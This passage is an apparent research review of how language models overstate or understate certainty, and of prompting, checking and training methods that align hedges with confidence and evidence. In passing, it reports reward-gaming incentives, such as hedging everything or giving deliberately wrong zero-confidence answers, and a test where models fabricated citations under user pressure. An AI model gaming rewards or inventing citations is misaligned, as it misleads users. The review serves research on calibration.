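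Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including a leading one, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. An ideal reward model would score a wrong answer higher with this hedge than without it, but all five scored the unhedged version higher. Their accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when that answer was hedged.

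Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias by finding the direction in the reward models' activations that separated hedged from plain answers, and deleting it. The reward models then tended to prefer plain wording on questions they had judged correctly and hedged wording on those they had got wrong. But the researchers didn't train any language models with the corrected scores, so their results can't show how much overconfidence the bias causes. Corrections can also go too far. Some recent reward models penalised correct answers for being long after their developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers.

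Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right, its expected score is 0.3 for guessing and 0 for "I don't know", so always guessing gives it a higher score on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know" would score higher.

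The incentive explains guessing better than overstatement. A test that checks only whether an answer contains "Paris" gives the same point to "Paris" and "probably Paris", so it does not discourage "probably". Kalai and colleagues also show that some false answers would arise even without these tests. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its initial training. This result does not cover how firmly the model words its claims.

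Newer findings show that training doesn't always push models towards assertive wording. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, reduces the reward by about 10 per cent for each hedge beyond a quota, because a model could otherwise improve its score by hedging everything. In the test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, all nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, yet chose weak phrases to express certainty. A general tendency towards confidence doesn't easily explain GPT-6 Astra's reluctance to say that a research question was unstudied.

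These experiments on reward models also used phrases about the speaker's confidence, such as "I'm not entirely sure", rather than wording that reports the strength of evidence. A developer could test that wording by having a reward model score pairs of study summaries that differ only in saying "lowers" or "may lower", where half of the studies justify "lowers". A reward model that scores "lowers" higher in every pair would train a model to overstate evidence, even if it didn't penalize "I think".

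## Correcting wording with prompts and rewriting

Most people who build on a language model can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions or edit what it writes. The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. More complex methods estimate the model's confidence and rewrite the answer to match, or compare each claim with its source.

### Asking a model to preserve certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as news. They used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. On average, certainty changed in 50.6 per cent of the paraphrases and 64.3 per cent of the news versions. Adding three instructions (preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, keep the original certainty) cut these figures to 40.1 and 41.9 per cent.

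The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the errors. Without it, paraphrases overstated the source's certainty 1.4 times as often as they understated it. With it, the two errors were about equally common, so the average looked balanced even though two paraphrases in five still differed from their source in certainty. Some of these differences may be trivial, because the judge counted even slight ones and people agree only weakly about them (an agreement score of 0.25, where 1 is perfect).

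The effect of simply telling a model to be accurate is hard to predict. It backfired in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, but the similar instruction against unsupported content did no harm here. Setting the temperature to 0 is no more reliable. It helped in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common.

A prompt can also lead a model to overstate claims. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave two OpenAI models carefully hedged paragraphs and asked for something "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions lost a hedge or gained a superlative or an unsupported number. When the prompt also contained rules that tied the text to the supplied evidence, 28 of 45 revisions still did. The rules helped more than this count suggests, because a revision was counted even if it lost only one hedge,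 and the total number of lost hedges fell from 151 to 40. But the test used only three paragraphs, all synthetic.

Models can stop following such rules when a user objects. In a related test, the models had to insert a placeholder wherever they had no source to cite. After the user replied that the editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o mini supplied a false or unauthorised citation for 26 of 36 topics, and GPT-5.2 for 2 of 24.

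Even a perfect paraphrase preserves any overstatement in the source. Correcting the overstatement requires judging the study, which the prompts against spin were meant to make the model do.

### Prompting a model to reflect on its confidence

When a model answers from memory, it has no source wording to preserve. *MetaFaith* instead prompts it to express its own confidence. A strong model, such as GPT-4o, writes instructions from a template, and the developer puts them in the system prompt, which the answering model receives before the user's message. The most effective version describes the answering model as very good at sensing how sure it is and gives examples of hedges. The model then writes one answer as usual, and researchers sample more answers only to score the result.

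Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models in the study averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on cMFG, a measure of faithful calibration. MetaFaith raised the average by up to 0.30. It scored up to 0.24 higher than a simple request to express uncertainty, and human judges comparing the two preferred MetaFaith's answers 83 per cent of the time.

The examples of hedges seem to account for much of the improvement. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, almost 0.69 with instructions that left out the description of self-awareness, and 0.75 with the full version. In the four models tested this way, the shorter instructions achieved roughly half to three-quarters of the full version's gain. Even a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the hedges are on the right claims, because a model that always sounds 50 per cent sure can score that high.

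The MetaFaith paper reports that the method largely preserves accuracy. In a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, however, accuracy fell from 31 to 28 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55 to 51 per cent for Qwen3 8B. GPT-5, a larger model, scored 0.61 with these prompts on the corrected scale, cMFG*, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Prompts meant to improve factual calibration can make faithful calibration worse. The Fact-and-Reflection prompt has a model state relevant facts and reason about them before giving its confidence. It lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.21 on the same factual questions.

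### Looking up a hedge that fits

In May 2026, Yeh and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration (RALC), which measures a model's confidence and then looks up a suitable hedge.

1. **Build a lexicon of hedges.** This happens once, in advance. Three large models supply hedging expressions, and another model inserts each one into statements that nobody could verify, so that knowledge of the facts can't affect the ratings. Three small models then rate how confident each statement sounds. The spread of ratings for each hedge becomes a Beta curve, like those that describe readers' interpretations.
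2. **Estimate confidence.** The model answers the question 20 times, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. If 16 answers say 1931, the confidence curve is Beta(16, 4), with an average of 0.8.
3. **Correct the estimate.** The model may be right less often than its consistency suggests. Using questions with known answers, the system fits two numbers, *w* and *b*, in the formula μ′ = σ(*w* × logit(μ) + *b*). Here μ is the original average, logit(μ) is ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)), and σ reverses the logit. If *w* is 1 and *b* is −0.98, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.6. The sum α + β stays at 20, so the new curve is Beta(12, 8).
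4. **Retrieve hedges.** The system shortlists the 30 hedges with the closest averages and picks the five whose whole curves are most similar to Beta(12, 8).
5. **Rewrite the answer.** A model receives the original answer and the five hedges, and might turn "The bridge opened in 1931" into "I'm inclined to think the bridge opened in 1931".

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC with five open models on three sets of questions. They report that it reduced Faithfulness Divergence, which compares wording with the truth, by up to 66 per cent, and a version of expected calibration error by up to 58 per cent. Both figures are averages across the models under favourable conditions, in which repeated answers supplied the confidence estimate and the system had fitted its correction to 30 per cent of the same question set.

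The reductions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, were smaller, at 22 and 50 per cent. Applying a correction to a different subject had mixed effects. A correction fitted to MMLU reduced Faithfulness Divergence on reading comprehension questions by 36 per cent, against 66 per cent for one fitted to those questions. But MMLU results improved more with a correction fitted to a different set than with one fitted to MMLU, apparently because the errors on MMLU followed no clear pattern.

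The lexicon seems useful. When Yeh and colleagues gave the rewriting model the corrected curve without any suggested hedges, its wording tracked the curve less closely. However, the same three small models rated both the hedges in the lexicon and the finished answers, so the test partly measures how consistent those models' ratings are. The team compared the models' ratings with human ones, but no people judged the rewritten answers. Answers that hedge every claim can also score well on both headline measures.

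### Making a claim less specific

A model with low confidence in an exact answer can also give a vaguer one. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a method that makes a claim less specific until claims of that kind meet a chosen error rate.

Suppose a model gives a novelist's year of birth 100 times, answering 1961 in 46 cases, 1962 in 18, 1960 in 12, 1958 in 10, 1963 in 9 and 1971 in 5. Another model builds a set of answers, starting with the most common and adding the most similar ones, so it adds 1963 before the more frequent 1958. The set grows from 1961 alone, which covers 46 answers, to 1960–1963, which covers 85. A model then replaces "born in 1961" with "born in the early 1960s", which fits every year in the set and none of the other answers.

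The developer decides how many answers a claim must cover by testing different thresholds on questions with known answers. Suppose the developer will tolerate an error rate of 10 per cent and tests a threshold of 80 answers. If 70 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the developer accepts the threshold, because so few errors would be very unlikely if the true rate were above 10 per cent. If 95 are wrong, the developer rejects it, because the true rate could easily be above 10 per cent and the result down to luck. At a threshold of 80, "born in 1961" covers too few answers, but "born in the early 1960s" covers enough.

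The guarantee has the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where ε is the acceptable error rate and α is the accepted risk that the test questions were misleading. It applies to the average over many questions, so the claim about this novelist may still be wrong. It also assumes that new questions are independent draws from the same population as the test questions. A developer who sets the threshold on trivia and then uses it for medical questions has no guarantee.

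The definition of an error matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues count any claim consistent with the truth as correct, however vague. Their grading instructions accept "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. In one test, the model wrongly said that the performer Pepi Litman was born in Kyiv. The vaguer claim that Litman was born in a cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine was still wrong, and the claim became correct only when it was reduced to a cultural centre somewhere in Ukraine.

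The full procedure takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate it. When they asked this model to rewrite the claim that a cricketer had played ten one-day internationals as a claim it could be confident in, it produced the claim that the number was a positive integer. It replaced another person's date of birth with a statement that no information about the date was available, which is a new claim and possibly a false one.

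### Why confidence can't correct a causal verb

| Method | What it needs | Extra work for each answer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith | Control of the system prompt | A longer prompt | Less accurate answers, or hedges on the wrong claims |
| RALC | A lexicon and questions with known answers | About 20 sampled answers and a rewrite | A poor confidence estimate, or a correction that doesn't suit the subject |
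| Conformal linguistic calibration | Questions with known answers, like those users will ask | Up to 100 sampled answers and several rewrites | Claims that are true but useless |

It makes sense to try MetaFaith first because it takes almost no work. RALC suits a developer who has answer keys and wants to keep the specific answer. Conformal linguistic calibration suits questions where an approximate answer is still useful, such as dates and places.

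All three methods take confidence as their input, so none alone corrects "causes" to "is associated with". If a model says that coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease in all twenty of its answers, there is no uncertainty for MetaFaith to express and there are no alternatives for the conformal method to include. RALC would weaken the claim only as much as the model's mistakes on other questions justified. If the answers varied, RALC might produce "coffee probably lowers the risk", which is less certain but still causal.

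*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) corrects a causal claim from an invented observational study of a programme by changing "reduced" to "was associated with lower". It warns that adding "may" or "suggests" would not by itself repair an unsupported causal claim. GRADE does permit "may reduce" for low-certainty evidence, but choosing between these phrases requires information about the study that a confidence score doesn't contain.

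### Checking each claim against its source

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the value of revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first did not. An experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) supports this. A Qwen model with access to tools made 33 unsupported claims in 512 final answers. It corrected all 33 when it received evidence against them, but none when it received a reply that contained no information. In a separate test of automatic checking, errors fell by a net 10 in 64 cases and no correct answer became wrong. These results concern unsupported claims in general. A model may find it harder to notice wording that is too strong for the evidence, such as "lowers" in place of "was associated with".

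*RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents, checks each section it drafts. One model splits the section into separate claims. The system retrieves five passages for each claim, and another model labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. If fewer than 80 per cent of the claims are supported, the system looks for more evidence and rewrites the section, up to three times. A section with ten claims can therefore pass with two overstatements.

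*Attributable by Construction* (2026) applies a stricter check, requiring the cited passages to support both the sentence as a whole and every separate fact in it. This catches an unsupported clause at the end of an otherwise accurate sentence. If a sentence still fails after a limited number of repairs, the system deletes it. Deletion makes the remaining text look more accurate but may remove something useful, so a tester should also measure how much of the original content remains.

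*VERITYGATE* (2026) checks whether each type of claim cites the type of evidence it requires. In the framework's own tests, models failed this check between 885 and 985 times each. One round of repair left between 652 and 841 errors, so telling a model which rule it had broken was usually not enough. The system then removed the claims that still failed. A developer could use such a check to require a randomised trial for every causal claim, but that would also reject well-supported claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

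*ScientistCrew* (2026) deals more directly with overstatement. Its claim checker first lists what a paper did not test, then checks every sentence that mentions one of those things or uses a universal word such as "all". Across five papers, people had marked five sentences as overstated. The checker caught four, compared with three for an earlier version without the list, and raised no more false alarms. One extra sentence is very little evidence, but the procedure takes little effort and would be well suited to checking whether a summary extends a result to people the study didn't include.

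A checking pass for claim strength could combine these ideas. For the adjusted coffee cohort, one model would read the study but not the draft, because the draft's confident tone might influence it. It would record the study's design, its participants, what the researchers adjusted for and the strongest wording the study allows. A second model would compare each sentence of the draft with that record, checking certainty, causation, scope and advice separately. "Coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease" fails on certainty, causation and scope. The replacement could be "Among adults aged 45 to 70 in one region, drinking three or more cups of coffee a day may slightly reduce the risk of kidney disease." The second model should also catch understatement, or the system will start hedging everything.

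Each rewrite can introduce a new error. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology findings, it made 20 per cent of them sound more certain after one round and 40 per cent after five. The checking pass should leave alone sentences that already match the evidence and compare every replacement with the study, not just the previous draft, because small changes can add up.

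## Training a model to hedge by its own confidence

RALC samples about twenty answers to every question before choosing a hedge. Training lets the developer do that work once, in advance, so that the model writes a suitable hedge on its first attempt. Some training methods aim at factual calibration, which requires questions with known answers, while others aim at faithful calibration.

The earliest methods produced short answers. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) found that small-talk chatbots' expressions of doubt were a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers trained a second program, a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was correct, and used its predictions to control how much doubt the chatbot expressed. This greatly improved the chatbot's calibration. In *Teaching Models to Express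 Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to label its answers to arithmetic problems with its own confidence, such as "C: high confidence" (an example from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*).

### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

A single confidence label is enough for the answer to a sum, but a paragraph makes many claims, and the model may be surer of some than of others. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores a paragraph by the probabilities that readers, after reading it, give for the answers to related questions. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to give well-calibrated probabilities.

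Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, using quiz questions with known answers, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic and had the model write several. A larger model combined these into one paragraph that stated how often each claim had appeared, and they then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

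In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a reader program received Llama's paragraph and the original question, listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. For the apple-barrel question, the trained model's paragraph gave *Treasure Island* a 75 per cent chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15 per cent, *Tom Sawyer* 5 per cent and some other book 5 per cent. *Treasure Island* is correct, so if the reader copied those figures, the reward would be ln 0.75 = −0.29, where 0 is perfect. If the answer had been *Tom Sawyer*, the reward would have been ln 0.05 = −3.00. Over many questions, the model gets the most reward when its paragraphs lead the reader to probabilities that match how often the answers are right.

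The table compares the result with a version of Llama that the researchers trained only to get facts right. Calibration error is the expected calibration error of the reader's forecasts or, for the biographies, of the claims themselves.

| Test | Facts only: accuracy | Facts only: calibration error | Reader forecasts: accuracy | Reader forecasts: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions, program as reader | 63.3% | 0.37 | 64.7% | 0.11 |
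| Quiz questions, human readers | 59.6% | 0.40 | 60.1% | 0.12 |
| Biomedical questions, program as reader | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Claims in short biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

The result with human readers is the most encouraging, because the model had learned only from a program's forecasts. Those readers were told to read as if they knew nothing about the topic. But many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which are hard to misread, so the test can't show that people would take "probably" to mean the level of confidence the model used it to express. On biomedical questions, the forecasts were still off by an average of 34 percentage points.

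Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy on biographies to a larger share of imprecise claims, which are easier to get right. In a paragraph about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75 per cent confidence that Byrne had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. The only claim it stated as certain was that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, which would be hard to disprove.

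### Fine-tuning on hedged samples

Band's reward requires an answer key. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, doesn't, because it compares the model's answers only with one another. The training data come from five steps:

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. Another program splits each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step because at least 98 per cent of the answers contained only one claim.
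3. A program compares each claim with the other nine answers. The model's confidence in the claim is the share of them that don't contradict it.
4. A fixed table converts that share into a hedge. "Likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90, and "certain" anything above 0.90. At the other end, "impossible" covers anything up to 0.10.
5. The hedged claims become an answer for the model to learn from.

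Suppose seven of the ten answers name Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* and the other three each name a different person. An answer that names Allen agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.67 and it becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." Each of the other three answers contradicts all the rest, so its confidence is 0 and it gets the word "impossible". All ten answers go into the training data, so the trained model should still name Allen about seven times in ten and change only its wording.

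The researchers used 5,654 questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about facts such as who directed a film or where someone was born. Making the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning a model took about two and a half hours on one graphics chip. Fine-tuning raised the faithful calibration of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on the cMFG scale. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it to 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other sets of factual questions. A different list of nine hedges worked slightly better than the original.

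The word "impossible" is too strong, though. The trained model attached it to 34 per cent of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" to another 20 per cent. A model with little confidence in a name should express doubt about it, but "It is impossible that Bryan Elsley directed the film" expresses certainty that he didn't, and is false if he did. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would express the doubt better.

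The researchers' accuracy measure misses such mistakes. They counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" would count as correct. By this measure, the 13B model's accuracy on PopQA fell only from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent. The model still produced the right names about as often, but this measure doesn't show whether its sentences were true.

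The model also hedged some answers it should have stated plainly. Of 932 answers, 94 were less faithful than the original model's, and faithfulness fell most on questions where the model had high confidence.

### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models that reason through a problem before answering. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence as well and subtracted a penalty, the squared error familiar from the Brier score:

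reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70 per cent of the time. The table shows what it would earn at different values of *q*.

| Stated confidence | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
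| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of 0.7, the true rate, and falls off equally on both sides. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The subtracted term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining *p*² grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

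The second property matters because a model might otherwise learn to give deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0, which are perfectly calibrated. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty would encourage this, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. Band's logarithmic reward avoids the problem because it depends on the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer, and a paragraph of deliberate mistakes would leave that probability low.

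Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model sometimes lacked text it needed. With the ordinary reward, it answered 63.0 per cent of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37. With the penalty, the error fell to 0.03 and accuracy to 62.1 per cent.

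On six other sets of questions, ordinary training raised the calibration error from 0.40 in the untrained model to 0.46. Training with the penalty reduced it to 0.21, and accuracy was slightly higher. Using a separate model trained to predict which answers were right gave an error of 0.24, but a developer would have to run two large models instead of one.

The calibration error of 0.03 makes the trained model look better informed about individual answers than it was. The model had learned its overall success rate very well, but was much worse at recognising which answers were likely to be wrong. A model that got 62.1 per cent right and always stated a confidence of 62.1 per cent would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, only a little better. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the trained model gives the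 right one higher confidence about 69 per cent of the time.

In this experiment, a model could learn to be less confident when the paragraphs it needed were missing, so the experiment comes closer to testing whether claims match evidence than a quiz answered from memory. But the model only had to judge whether the paragraphs contained the answer, not how well a study supported it.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

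In June 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and training pushes these scores towards its intrinsic confidence. Training also rewards the model for accurately assessing how good its scores are.

1. **Learn the format.** The researchers fine-tune the model on 1,800 answers in which each sentence has a score based on agreement with twenty further answers.
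2. **Choose the questions.** The model answers PopQA questions and rates, from 0 to 100, how well its wording matches its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
3. **Reward matching scores.** The model writes 32 answers to each question. Each sentence earns 1 − (stated confidence − intrinsic confidence)². The average over the sentences counts twelve times as much as getting the answer right. There are also smaller rewards for factual calibration and for using the correct format.
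4. **Ask for a self-judgement.** The model predicts, from 0 to 1, how well an answer's scores match its confidence.
5. **Turn scores into words.** After training, another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaces each score with a hedge that people have rated at about the same level of confidence.

This kind of reinforcement learning compares each answer with the others to the same question. An answer that earns more than the group's average has a positive advantage, and training makes similar answers more likely. If an answer's faithfulness is above average, RLMF multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*, where

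*Z* = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

The actual match is the share of sentences whose score is within 0.1 of the intrinsic confidence. If three of an answer's four sentences have scores that close, the actual match is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.65, *Z* is 0.99, and an advantage of 0.6 becomes 1.19. If it predicted 0.25, *Z* is 0.75, and the same advantage becomes 1.05. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no boost, because otherwise the model could gain by giving bad scores and correctly predicting that they were bad.

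The next table gives averages over ten sets of questions. The Brier score here compares the model's intrinsic confidence with whether its answers were right, and lower is better.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Accuracy | Brier score | Qwen3 8B: cMFG* | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
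| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without *Z* | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF, numerical scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF raised faithful calibration from 0.60 to 0.84 in Llama and from 0.54 to 0.83 in Qwen. Both final scores are above the 0.75 that a model could get by always sounding 50 per cent sure. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, even with a prompt similar to MetaFaith's. These larger models had little or no time to reason and no training for the task, so the comparison shows what special training can do for a small model but doesn't show how well a large one could learn. The larger models also had far more knowledge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78 per cent of the answers right.

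The paper's headline result is that RLMF improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63 per cent, from 0.51 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. One bad training run probably accounts for much of that gap. Without *Z*, the smaller Qwen3 4B and 1.7B reached 0.76 and 0.75, so it's odd that the 8B model ended up below its own starting point. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning often led models to write gibberish, which may explain the low score. Adding *Z* raised the score of each of the other three models by 0.07, which is still a worthwhile improvement, and avoiding failed runs would be useful in itself.

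RLMF did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on some measures. Llama's Brier score was worse, at 0.26 against 0.20, though better than before training, and Qwen3 8B's accuracy was two points lower. The choice of training questions had a larger effect on accuracy. When Qwen3 8B was trained on three other sets of questions instead of PopQA, its accuracy fell from 55 per cent to between 41 and 47 per cent. Its faithfulness score, cMFG*, stayed at 0.81, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the loss.

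The researchers say the method trains on one set of questions and works on ten, but the 1,800 answers used to teach the model the format came from all ten sets. Without this format training, Qwen3 8B averaged only about 0.69, although Llama's average fell much less. Some of Qwen's apparent ability to handle new kinds of questions may therefore come from having seen examples of them.

Three graduate students compared the hedges in sets of answers from RLMF and FUT, and preferred RLMF's at least 95 per cent of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. FUT kept repeating its nine phrases. The students judged the style of the hedges but didn't report how likely they thought each claim was.

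The largest model in the FUT study had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that Liu and colleagues trained had 8 billion. Their method worked about equally well from 1.7 to 8 billion, which is some reason to expect it to work in larger models too. But a much larger model already knows more and has had much more training, and the experiments can't show whether the same rewards would improve its hedging without damaging something else.

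### When the model is sure and the evidence is weak

All four methods tie the wording to a probability based on whether the model's answers agree with each other, with an answer key or with both. A model can be consistently sure of a claim that rests on one weak study, such as that the herbal remedy cures insomnia.

FUT would make the wording of this claim worse. If all ten answers agree that the remedy cures insomnia, the model's confidence is 1.0, and the training data will contain the sentence "It is certain that the remedy cures insomnia", which is a stronger claim than the original answer. The FUT paper acknowledges that the method doesn't prevent a model from being "confidently wrong", but this sentence would overstate the evidence even if the remedy worked.

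RLMF would also discourage the model from expressing doubt. If the model gave the claim a score of 0.4 instead of 1.0, its faithfulness reward would fall by 4.32, from 12 to 7.68. If the answer key marked the claim as false, the lower score would raise the factual calibration reward by only 0.84. If the key marked it as true, the lower score would reduce that reward too.

Giving the model the study wouldn't solve the problem. FUT and RLMF, like MetaFaith and RALC, would not lead a model to change "lowers" to "was associated with". FUT aims to leave the content of claims unchanged, and RLMF's rewriting step explicitly forbids altering the claims.

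Training on an answer key could somewhat help a model match its confidence to the evidence. Claims based on one small study probably turn out to be false more often than those based on several large trials. If the training questions included enough claims of both kinds, and the model could tell them apart, Band's or Damani's reward would teach it to be less confident about claims based on one small study. Quiz questions don't provide these examples, and many medical claims have no settled answer to train on.

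Even then, a well-calibrated model might estimate a 30 per cent chance of success both for the herbal remedy, which has one tiny study, and for a drug with mixed results from three large trials. A patient couldn't tell from the figure which treatment researchers had tested thoroughly.

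## Training a model on graded evidence

No published study appears to have trained a language model to match its wording to a graded scale of evidence. Researchers have trained models to decide whether evidence is sufficient and to detect overstated claims, and a training procedure could combine these abilities.

### Training on evidence without a graded scale

Bi, Wang and Ma came closest in *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026). They trained a model to investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model requests evidence from a case file, a few items at a time. It then either names a cause and closes the case, or leaves the case open and describes what is missing. For most cases, the right decision depends on whether the official report determined the cause. In one case, a small plane hit trees after take-off. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised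 the test, and the official finding was a loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. The untrained model blamed an engine failure and closed the case.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 545 example investigations by GPT-6 Sol, then tested it on 64 cases with official reports.

| Result | Untrained model | Fine-tuned model | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right cause | 54% | 56% | 84% |
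| Overstated the evidence | 97% | 35% | 91% |
| Named the right cause without overstating | 3% | 43% | 9% |
| Drop in closed cases without the key evidence | 6 points | 26 points | 7 points |

For the last row, the researchers took 23 cases and removed the evidence behind the conclusion. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items instead, so the drop isn't just a result of having fewer items. Fine-tuning barely improved the model's ability to find causes, but it made the model much more careful about claiming to have found one. The size of the improvement depends on which model judges the answers. The overstatement figures in the table are from GPT-6 Sol's judgments, while Claude Sonnet 5 found overstatement in 11 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and 55 per cent of Gemini's.

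The model only had to choose between open and closed. An open case could include both a cause with moderate support and one with almost none, but a reader would want different wording for each.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a model to estimate the probability of a hypothesis from up to 16 experimental results of varying strength. One such hypothesis is that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain kind of cancer cell. The reward was 1 minus the squared error of the estimate. Before training, the model changed its estimates far too much after each new result. If it moved from 50 to 80 per cent, the outcomes justified a move to only about 54 per cent on average. After training, the outcomes justified a move to about 77 per cent. This is good evidence that a model can learn how much a result should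 count, but the model's probabilities don't show how thoroughly researchers have tested a claim.

*EvidenceRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for diagnoses and legal answers that agree with retrieved evidence. The method depends on that evidence being reliable, so a model could earn a high reward for repeating an overstatement from a weak study.

### Data on overstated claims

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims for *RIGOURATE* from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, along with the text, tables and figures that supported each claim. Eight language models scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. Adding the reviews raised the average score by only 0.028. The scores agreed fairly well (0.62, where 1 is perfect) with those of two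 human raters, who checked only 30 claims.

Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on these scores raised its agreement with the eight models' average from 0.32 to 0.58. The best model without this training reached 0.49. A model can therefore learn to predict the eight models' average overstatement score, but it would also learn any mistakes they share.

In a case study, James and colleagues kept one paper's evidence fixed and changed the claim. The version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1 for overstatement, and the one beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85. The stronger claim should score higher, but a program could produce this result by recognising "prove" as a strong word, without using the evidence. A better test would keep "we formally prove" and add a proof to the evidence, which should lower the score. The scale also stops at 0, so it can't measure understatement, and a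 model rewarded for low scores could learn to claim almost nothing.

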